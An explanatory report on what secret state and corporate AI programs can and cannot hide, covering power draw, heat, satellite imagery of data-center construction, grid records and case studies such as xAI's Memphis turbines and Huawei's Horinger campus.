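# What secret state and corporate AI programs can hide and what they cannot

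## What makes an AI program secret, and what outsiders need to know

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies do most of that work, and part of it is public. They announce their models, and their buildings are large enough for anyone to find in satellite images. A secret AI program would be a similar effort that a government or company hid from outsiders, wholly or in part. How much the owner could hide depends largely on the part of the program. A training method that only two people know is much easier to keep secret than a site that draws as much electricity as San Diego.

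### Ingredients and stages

Frontier AI needs chips, electricity, buildings, skilled people, data and algorithms. AI chips are processors designed for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, and the processing capacity they supply is called compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls chips the "fundamental substrate" of the field. It favors tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers, partly because the chain is narrow and partly because several scattered sites can share one training job. Large numbers of chips also need power, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing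 equipment.

The people who work on a secret program can also reveal it, since they change jobs and talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways for states to check on each other's AI work, and three of them depend on the workforce: whistleblower programs, interviews, and ordinary intelligence collection.

Data and algorithms are information, so a developer can copy them or lock them away like any other file. They also affect how much hardware a program needs. Researchers use the term algorithmic efficiency for how much capability a training method yields from a given amount of compute. A developer with a more efficient method needs fewer chips for the same result, and so a smaller building and power supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of whether inspectors could enforce an AI treaty, lists this among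 the reasons hidden facilities will become harder to find.

A program also passes through stages, though they overlap. During the build-up, its owner buys chips, secures power, builds facilities and hires staff. The developer then trains a model on data, often using thousands of chips for several months. It tests the model, may use it in-house, and may eventually release it. Most physical signatures (traces of an activity that outsiders can observe) date from the build-up. Once a site is running, the developer can train and test one model after another without further construction. The result may be an internal-only model, which the developer uses but has not released, and outsiders may have no direct sign that it exists.

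### Two units of size

Comparisons between programs need a common measure, and the usual ones are IT power and the H100-equivalent.

IT power is the electricity that a data center's computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI divides power use into four nested categories: the chips, the servers that hold them, all the IT equipment including the switches between servers, and the whole facility. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts and a total facility capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. An analyst who compares one site's IT power with another's facility power will be off by 20 to 50 percent, even if both figures are accurate.

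An H100-equivalent is a unit of compute equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. To get it, Epoch AI adds up the theoretical peak speed of all the AI chips at a site, in calculations on 8-bit numbers, and divides by the peak speed of one H100:

H100-equivalents = total operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100s. The unit measures how much computing the hardware could do at most, not the number of chips in the building or the work they actually do.

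Sites can rank differently by power than by compute. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest known by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, and Epoch AI puts its compute at 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has less power (946 megawatts) but more compute (1,112,000 H100-equivalents), because compute per megawatt depends on the chips used.

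### Three degrees of secrecy

People use "secret" for at least three arrangements, and an outsider's chances of learning about the program differ in each. In a covert program, the owner hides the program's existence. In a classified but acknowledged program, the owner admits the program exists but hides its contents. Ordinary company confidentiality relies only on contracts and a decision not to publish, with no state classification.

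The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024) distinguishes between acknowledged and unacknowledged special access programs, which carry tighter security than their classification level would normally require. Officials may affirm that an acknowledged program exists, but its technologies, materials or techniques stay classified. They may not confirm that an unacknowledged program exists to anyone who lacks authorization. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) cites Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defense, as a program that was once unacknowledged. Waived programs are more restricted still, and the department briefs only a few senior members of Congress and their staff about them, so even the most closely held programs are known to some people outside them.

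The best recent example of a covert program is a project to build chipmaking machines, not AI models. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits and which only ASML had mastered. Beijing hid the project, though it was open about wanting its own chip industry. One recruit received an identity card under a false name along with his signing bonus, and inside the laboratory he met former colleagues who were also using aliases. The wider semiconductor effort, which the electronics company Huawei helps to coordinate, involves thousands of engineers, and Huawei keeps its teams apart so that few employees know the effort's scope. The project stayed secret until people with knowledge of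 it spoke to reporters, by which time the prototype filled most of a factory floor.

Classified but acknowledged AI work is now routine in the United States. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from the War Department (the renamed defense department), lists eight companies that will supply AI for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was not clear what the military would do with these tools. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) disclosed the name of its Venado supercomputer, its chips, its world ranking (19th) and the OpenAI model that it runs on a classified network for nuclear weapons laboratories. In September 2026 a Pentagon under secretary told reporters that a move away from Anthropic's models on classified systems was about 90 percent complete,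 according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

In these cases a government is using models that companies built, which is a smaller undertaking than building frontier AI itself. That distinction may be becoming less clear. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to let companies train models on classified data inside accredited data centers. That plan, too, was public before any such training began.

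Companies can keep a great deal secret without any state involvement. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from larger firms such as Oracle and Amazon. Epoch AI notes that the terms for any particular data center are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of the site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use. But company secrecy is weaker than a state's. Reuters found that after ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets, he filed for bankruptcy and carried on in Beijing.

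One site can involve all three arrangements. A company might announce a data center, keep the tenant's name confidential, and host government work there that nobody acknowledges.

### Existence, size, purpose and progress

An outsider may want to know whether a program exists, how large it is, what it is for, or how far it has got. Outsiders can often learn one of these without learning the others, and much confusion about "detecting" secret AI comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to all four.

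If an electricity utility's records show a customer drawing a steady 10 megawatts day and night, the utility knows that a large facility exists. If the facility holds AI chips of the H100 generation, the utility can also estimate its size, since Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the utility cannot infer the facility's purpose from the load alone, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also run around the clock, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Nor can it judge an AI program's progress, because the load would look much the same whether the model in training was a failure or the best in the world.

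Human sources and satellites tend to have opposite strengths. The people who spoke to Reuters about the Shenzhen machine knew its purpose and progress quite precisely, which no satellite could have shown. They knew that it generated extreme ultraviolet light and had not yet produced a working chip.

Ownership and location can also mislead. Customers can use many large machines remotely through cloud services, so a program might own no data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location does not determine who uses it. Baker and colleagues account for this in their scheme for verifying treaties by separating the search for hidden data centers from checks on what known ones do, since a state could pass one and fail the other.

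A gap in the public record is not evidence of secrecy either. Epoch AI uses open-source intelligence, the analysis of information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as permits and commercial satellite images. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is presumably in smaller or foreign sites that nobody has catalogued yet, and their owners may not have tried to hide them.

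### How much a signature is worth

The worth of a signature depends on how often it would turn up anyway. Its diagnostic value is the ratio

P(signature | program) ÷ P(signature | no program)

or, in words, how much likelier the signature is if a secret program exists than if it does not. A ratio of 1 means that the signature is useless as evidence, however striking it looks.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a site houses a secret AI program, and then observes a signature with a diagnostic value of 4. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17 percent. That is more than triple the original estimate, but the site still probably has no secret program. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such sites, 50 would house a program and 950 would not. If the signature appears at 80 percent of the sites with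 a program and 20 percent of those without, it appears at 40 sites with a program and 190 without, and 40 out of 230 is about 17 percent.

The starting estimate matters as much as the ratio. An analyst who began at 1 percent would end near 4 percent, and one who began at 20 percent would end at 50. A second signature of the same strength would take an analyst at 17 percent to about 46, but only if it were independent of the first signature. A high electricity bill and a large cooling plant are nearly one piece of evidence, because the same machines cause both.

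The value of a piece of evidence also depends on the question it is used to answer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite survey data in which 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 43 percent of larger ones. A 10-megawatt computing facility can fit into 2,000 square meters. If every such facility had cooling towers, a small building used for heavy computing would be about 33 times as likely to have them as a small building in ordinary commercial use. For large buildings, the ratio would be a little over 2. Between a secret AI project and a commercial one of the same size, it would be close to 1, since both have to get rid of the same heat.

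An owner can therefore hide a program's signature in two ways. The owner can suppress it by burying cables or disguising purchases, or operate where plenty of innocent activity produces the same signature. The commercial AI boom provides this second kind of cover without anyone having to arrange it.

### From detection to warning

Warning means judging, early enough to act, that a program exists or is near a dangerous capability. It requires someone both to detect the program's signature and to interpret it correctly.

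In the Shenzhen case, analysts seem to have misinterpreted the public evidence, at least outside government. A former head of light source technology at ASML was leading a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. A research institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists. Yet in April 2025, when the prototype was finished or nearly finished, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Each piece of evidence was consistent with a long and unsuccessful research effort, which most observers expected.

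Time is especially short for AI. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a government that noticed the cleared land immediately but spent a year debating its purpose would have used more than half of that time. How early outsiders need to know depends on how they plan to respond and what they want to prevent. Reuters published its account in December 2025, too late to affect construction of the prototype. But the government's target for working chips was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, so there were still several years before the expected arrival of the capability Washington had been trying to prevent.

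## Electric power and heat

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working in step for days or months, and they draw close to their full rated power for most of that time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this demand to an industrial load that stays fairly constant from hour to hour. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta manages power at one of its data centers, notes that the chips and the building cost far more than the electricity. Leaving a chip idle therefore wastes more money than it saves. An owner who ran the chips for only 12 hours a day, to look more like an ordinary business, would need twice as many to finish on the same date.

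Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, and the data leaving the building carries a negligible amount. Power lost in delivery also becomes heat, including the 4 to 6 percent that Mughees and colleagues give for server power supplies. A site that draws 10 megawatts must therefore remove about 10 megawatts of heat, whatever its chips are computing, and its cooling equipment is often visible from above.

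### From chips to megawatts

Nvidia rates the H100 chip at 700 watts, but a chip cannot run alone. A standard server holds eight H100s along with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and its rating is 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, points out that real jobs use about 80 percent of that rating, which brings the figure down to roughly 1 kilowatt. So, for hardware of the H100 generation:

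10,000 H100-equivalents × about 1 kilowatt = about 10 megawatts of IT power

Cooling and other overhead add to the power that computing draws. Mughees and colleagues assume an extra 10 to 20 percent, while Parshall assumes 60 percent for small hidden clusters with ordinary air conditioning. Ten megawatts of computing could therefore appear on a utility's meter as 11 megawatts at an efficient site and 16 at an inefficient one. Analysts also disagree about how much power to assume per server. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, use the server's full rated power and conclude that 20 megawatts could support about 16,000 H100s, while Parshall's figure would give 20,000.

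The size of a training run depends on its length as well as its speed. The highest limit in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is 10²⁷ operations. Parshall estimates that a run of that size would occupy about 20,000 H100s for two years. It would draw 32 megawatts on average, including cooling.

### Why power is an unsteady measure of compute

These conversions between power and compute hold only for one generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. Compute would grow 4.5-fold while power grew by two-thirds.

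The range is wider still from building to building. Each of the five has 79 megawatts of IT power, and subtracting each of Epoch AI's running totals from the next gives the compute that each building adds:

| Building | In operation | H100-equivalents added | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 0.71 |
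| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.20 |

An analyst who knew only that a building held 79 megawatts of computing equipment could be wrong about its compute by a factor of ten. The last two rows are forecasts for buildings whose construction had not started in May 2026, but even the first three rows differ by a factor of nearly three.

An owner can therefore add compute without adding power. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with the kind that Epoch AI expects in Building 5, and the cooling could handle them, Building 1's compute would rise tenfold and its electricity use might hardly change. An analyst can narrow the range of possible compute by finding out which chips the owner installed and when, but electricity readings don't show this.

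The way a site is run adds more error to estimates based on its power use. Meta's 150-megawatt site holds about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Its engineers calculated that the site would do the most work with each chip limited to 80 percent of its maximum power, because the power saved could run more chips. An analyst who correctly allowed for cooling and other equipment, but assumed that every chip ran at maximum power, would underestimate the number of chips. The site also needs more cooling in summer, so its meter reading can rise in July without any increase in computing.

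### Who can observe the power

The local utility often learns of a large site early, because the owner has to ask it for a connection. Mathews (2025) reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power* that Memphis's utility was still working to meet the AI company xAI's first requests when xAI announced a rapid expansion.

Once a site is running, the utility's meters record its load, and utilities already search such records for signs of concealed activity. Sacramento's municipal utility sent police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, according to Parshall. A 10-megawatt site draws about 2,600 times that much. Bypassing the meter does not necessarily hide the load. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering its local lines with the total on its customers'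 meters, traced the gaps, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

All of this requires the utility's cooperation and, in practice, the host state's consent. Utility records are a serious risk for a company hiding from its own government, but a government hiding its own program can keep them to itself. A foreign analyst would then need espionage, hacking or a treaty to get them.

Large sites take their power from substations and high-voltage lines, where grid companies have their own recorders. Access to the recordings again depends on the host state, but some events are too large to hide. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a fault on a Virginia power line in July 2024 that made about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load switch to backup power. In July 2026 a similar fault knocked about 3,800 megawatts off the grid. From each event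 the public could learn the minimum size of the region's computing load, but not how much of it was AI. The substations stand in the open, so satellites can photograph them without anyone's permission.

An owner can avoid the utility by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and one that may come to look normal as governments encourage data centers to supply their own electricity. But a power plant needs fuel, gives off exhaust and heat, and in many countries requires a permit, so fuel suppliers and environmental regulators learn about it. In the United States, Parshall notes, a plant's output also appears in monthly generation reports and emissions data. A host state could withhold all of these documents, but the heat would be harder to hide.

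Thermal cameras record that heat as infrared light. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu, which sells the images, says they can show investors which cooling units and substations are active, sometimes weeks before an owner announces that a site is open. Satellites pass over every country without needing permission. Drones and aircraft get much closer and record more detail, but they need access to the airspace, which a hostile state would refuse.

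### The gas turbines in Memphis

The best public test of thermal imaging at an AI site comes from Memphis, where xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first data center in mid-2024. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* gives the site's reported capacity as 150 megawatts and its original grid connection as 8 megawatts. Gas turbines supplied the rest until the connection reached 150 megawatts in November 2024. Before then, an analyst who judged the site by its grid connection could have underestimated its capacity by a factor of almost 19.

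In August 2024 local campaigners believed that the xAI site had 18 turbines. By the following spring it had 35, all without permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a nonprofit legal group. Local officials, not xAI directly, said that only 15 were running. Thermal images that the center released in April 2025 showed nearly all 35 running. The software developer Simon Willison, citing the *Guardian*, puts the number giving off heat at 33 and attributes the figure of 15 to the mayor of Memphis.

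The project's defenders did not dispute the turbine count. Willison quotes a webinar speaker who said that xAI needed no permits because the rules allowed temporary sources for up to 364 days. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* announced that the site had its grid power and that xAI would start removing turbines. About half of those in operation would stay in use until a second substation opened, which the chamber expected in the fall of 2025, and would then serve as backup. The law center had hoped that the county health department would step in, but Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* cites one of the center's attorneys as saying that it never did.

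xAI went on to build a larger plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* describes an array of nearly 500 megawatts, still on the truck trailers that had delivered it. Floodlight's thermal drone footage, from late January 2026, showed those turbines running without a state permit. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued. In June the US government intervened on xAI's side, as DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reported, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. A federal judge has since refused to dismiss the suit, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, so the case is going ahead.

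The Memphis images showed how many turbines were running, while an ordinary photograph could have shown only that there were 35. Neither kind of image could have shown what the chips were used for. In the Mississippi case, the Defense Department provided some of that information when it defended the data center, disclosing that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. The Memphis images came from an open country, where a nonprofit could publish them and reporters could fly a drone near the site. Outsiders seeking the same evidence from a closed country would probably have to rely on satellites.

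### Other sites with similar loads

An analyst who finds a large, steady load still has to work out what it is. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, each with 70 percent confidence. They thought they had probably missed many smaller company-owned sites and many in China, and the construction boom since then has presumably raised the numbers. Only a small fraction of the large sites held a major AI cluster at the time, and a smaller site would have been harder to single out because there were so many more of them.

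Smelters, cryptocurrency mines and other round-the-clock power users can also resemble AI data centers, and SatVu's own demonstration image shows a bitcoin mine in Texas. Far fewer sites have much higher loads. Parshall counts on the order of fifty US industrial sites that average 150 megawatts or more, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining, steel and chip manufacturing, so an undocumented site of that size would stand out.

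Offices and shops are easier to rule out because most of them close at night. Their load factor, average load divided by peak load, is typically about 0.5, while that of a cluster that trains models continuously is close to 1. Parshall searched a set of real meter readings for commercial buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts and have a load factor above 0.9, and 6 of 796 buildings qualified. If nearly every AI cluster also qualified, meeting both criteria would have a diagnostic value of more than 100 against an ordinary commercial building, but close to 1 against a smelter or another data center.

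Even the commercial comparison is uncertain. In a computer model of the US building stock, only about 7 or 8 of 492,000 such buildings had a load this flat, but at the rate found in the metered buildings, about 3,700 would. The metered buildings were not a representative sample, and the model may leave out unusual buildings, so the true number of false leads could be anywhere between these two figures.

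### What load patterns can show about training

Hourly power records can help separate training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests). When the requests come from the public, the load rises and falls over the day and the week, as Mughees and colleagues explain, while a training load stays level. But if a company uses its own models in-house for automated research jobs that run all night, the inference load can look as level as a training load.

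A faster pattern is more specific to training. The chips compute together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, and their power drops by about 30 percent during the pause. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a whole facility could detect this pattern. In five-minute samples, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the samples without a main training run. A day contains 288 such samples, so that error rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site without a main training run. To reduce false alarms, they also combined the evidence from a full day. Even when the operator tried to disguise the pattern, the combined test caught at least 87 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

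These results come from simulated power data, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. The method also needs at least two readings a second from a meter that the operator cannot tamper with. Most commercial meters in the United States record usage every 15 minutes or hour, which is at least 1,800 times too slow. A utility's archive can therefore show that a load is flat but not that it pulses, and a foreign analyst would have neither the archive nor the meter. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that it would be hard to classify workloads by power use against a well-resourced state. Kimpson and colleagues give reason for more optimism, but only at sites that inspectors already know about and can reach.

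Grid recorders can sometimes pick up the same kind of rhythm. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a year of high-speed records from Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia, in which data-center power swung about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the swings for grid instability and recognized them as a computing workload only after longer analysis.

A rhythm like this is evidence of a repeating schedule, but not necessarily of training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference, other repetitive computing and even the hardware's control systems could set off their detector. The rhythm alone also does not reveal the size of the run. Heavy industry can produce abrupt swings too. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites a Texas grid reliability official who compared the load profiles of AI data centers to those of steel mills.

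The pattern may also fade even where nobody is trying to hide anything. Rapid swings in load can destabilize a grid, so utilities have begun to restrict them. Southern Company, for example, caps the repeating part of a facility's load at 10 megawatts for cycles lasting 0.2 to 10 seconds, a range that includes the training rhythm. Owners can meet such limits with batteries and other equipment that smooths the load, so a meter outside the building would record less of the rhythm.

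## Construction seen from satellites and in public records

A data center big enough for frontier AI takes a year or more to build, and any satellite passing over can photograph most of the outdoor work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages in order: cleared land, the layout of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, and then cooling equipment and substations. The last stage is commissioning, when the owner tests the systems and starts the machines. Most projects take 18 to 30 months from first concept to commissioning.

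Analysts can follow the early stages of construction for free using frequent images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose ten-meter pixels are sharp enough to show bare earth and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters. A recent commercial image of that quality costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can obscure the site in both kinds of image.

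The federation's analyst used free satellite images to follow Khazna's construction of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows the site's outline and the start of a road. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows that crews had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026. On this project the images showed progress more accurately than the press releases did, though the analyst already knew the site's location.

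SynMax, a satellite analytics company, has surveyed many more sites. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the *Financial Times* used SynMax's data to identify US projects likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny that they are behind. Work may still be continuing on a late project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found active development at all seven of the project's US sites in April, though only the one in Abilene, Texas, was running.

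### How early each signature appears

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Huawei Horinger* contain unusually detailed timelines for the Indiana site and a campus in Inner Mongolia, respectively. Together, the timelines give rough lead times for each signature.

| Signature | Time before operation | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit filed | About 22 months (projected) | New Carlisle, Buildings 19–32 |
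| Land clearing begins | 16 to 20 months before the first building runs | New Carlisle and Horinger |
| Building shell begins | 18 to 24 months before that building is at or near full capacity | Huawei's Wuhu and Horinger campuses |
| Roof complete | 5 to 9 months | New Carlisle |
| Backup generators going in | 3 to 6 months | New Carlisle |
| Exterior complete, with cooling | 3 to 4 months | Horinger |

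Land clearing seems to start later than the shells only because its row counts time only until the first building opens, and that building is usually the fastest. Substations and roads are less useful for dating a project. At New Carlisle, a substation for the next phase was visible in May 2026, almost two years before the projected opening, although the federation's list puts substations near the end. At Horinger, crews had mostly finished paving around one building 11 months before it began operating.

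Some of these intervals are partly assumptions. Epoch AI dated the opening of New Carlisle's first seven buildings to June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for over five months. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 chips were running there, but did not say when they had started. Epoch AI then used five months from finished roof to opening as a rule of thumb for later buildings, and added four months for two whose surrounding equipment was unfinished.

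A building can look finished from the outside before it is operating. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building on the Vineland campus that had all its rooftop cooling in place in March 2026, five months after its reported startup date. A drone thermal survey showed that it was not operating.

### From cooling fans to chips

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from other large buildings: cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators along the walls, and a nearby substation. A warehouse of the same size has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead. Epoch AI uses these features to confirm that a site is an AI data center and then estimate what it contains.

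Epoch AI's researchers usually find candidate data centers in company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media, and then look for the buildings in satellite images. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, they searched Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta building in an Ohio business park and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites there.

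Next they identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat that each unit can remove. Since nearly all the electricity becomes heat, the cooling capacity gives an estimate of the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

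The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. For a building at Google's Omaha site, the model estimated that seven cooling towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the estimate. This match confirms the towers' cooling capacity, but not how much computing equipment the building holds.

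The third step goes from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other IT equipment)

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 500 watts would account for 870 watts of IT power. The type of chip is harder to establish because satellite images can't show it. Unless the owner has disclosed it, Epoch AI looks up which chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. Getting the chip type wrong can matter more than miscounting a fan, because compute per megawatt varies so much between chip generations.

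The last step is to compare the result with documents and any other evidence. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be double the model's estimate or half of it. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But it had tuned the model using the same reference data, so that range probably overstates the model's accuracy. A separate analysis suggests that 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic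 for a building of that size.

The cooling model does not work at New Carlisle, the largest known site by IT power. Like many Amazon data centers, the site cools its chips directly with air and has no obvious cooling plant outside, so Epoch AI relied on permits, generators and Amazon's own statements instead. Nobody could overlook 18 buildings of that size, but a single building of the same design would be easier to mistake for a warehouse. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

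### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method in China, where outsiders have fewer documents to check estimates against. The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, and one has no visible cooling equipment. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, and so need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye excluded that zone. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment, and the model estimated their IT power at 286 megawatts.

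At Horinger, the cooling equipment suggested which buildings held AI chips, although Scher and Thiergart had thought satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Huawei's documents supported the inference, since they describe servers on the campus designed mainly for training and running large models. The cooling equipment alone would also have been consistent with some other kind of dense computing.

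The images also helped show which buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had colored "ghosts," which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. These signs indicated that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026. For the fourth, Epoch AI used a local government announcement that the builder had completed an official filing in September, and allowed three more months for installing the servers.

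The 286 megawatts is therefore an upper limit. Epoch AI multiplies it by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development area, which gives about 216 megawatts for all four buildings. The three that were running account for 170 megawatts. The 76 percent is an average for the area, so the AI buildings could be fuller or emptier.

To estimate the chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed its own processors about four months after they were sold. That gave 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is worth about 0.76 H100-equivalents (the match with the occupancy rate is a coincidence), so:

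105,000 × 0.76 = about 80,000 H100-equivalents

The older chips bring the total to 81,000, about 7 percent of the 1,112,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Colossus 2. The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2's total if Epoch AI's figure is correct.

Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power, and the satellites mainly contributed the estimate of power. The lower figure of 7 percent, for computing capacity, assumes that the racks hold Huawei's chips, which do less computing per watt. If they held chips as efficient as those in Memphis, the same 170 megawatts would supply about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the roofs could look the same. Cottier and Bye checked the plausibility of their estimate against sales. It would mean that the campus had taken about 11 percent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold.

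### Sites that analysts have not found

Epoch AI's database covered only a small part of the world's AI compute at launch. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put the share at 15 percent in November 2025, and Koopmanschap and Barten still cited that figure in 2026. By December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46 percent.

A secret site would have less than a 46 percent chance of being in the database, because Epoch AI finds most sites through announcements or reports, and the owner of a secret site would avoid publicity. Epoch AI also looks mainly for large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure for it to find, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Its coverage is weaker abroad. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, lists 86 sites, of which three are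 in China, and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources.

Searching satellite images directly would avoid relying on publicity to find data centers. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier to do this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Small sites are harder to find partly because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site typically uses air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with outdoor units that look like ordinary air conditioning.

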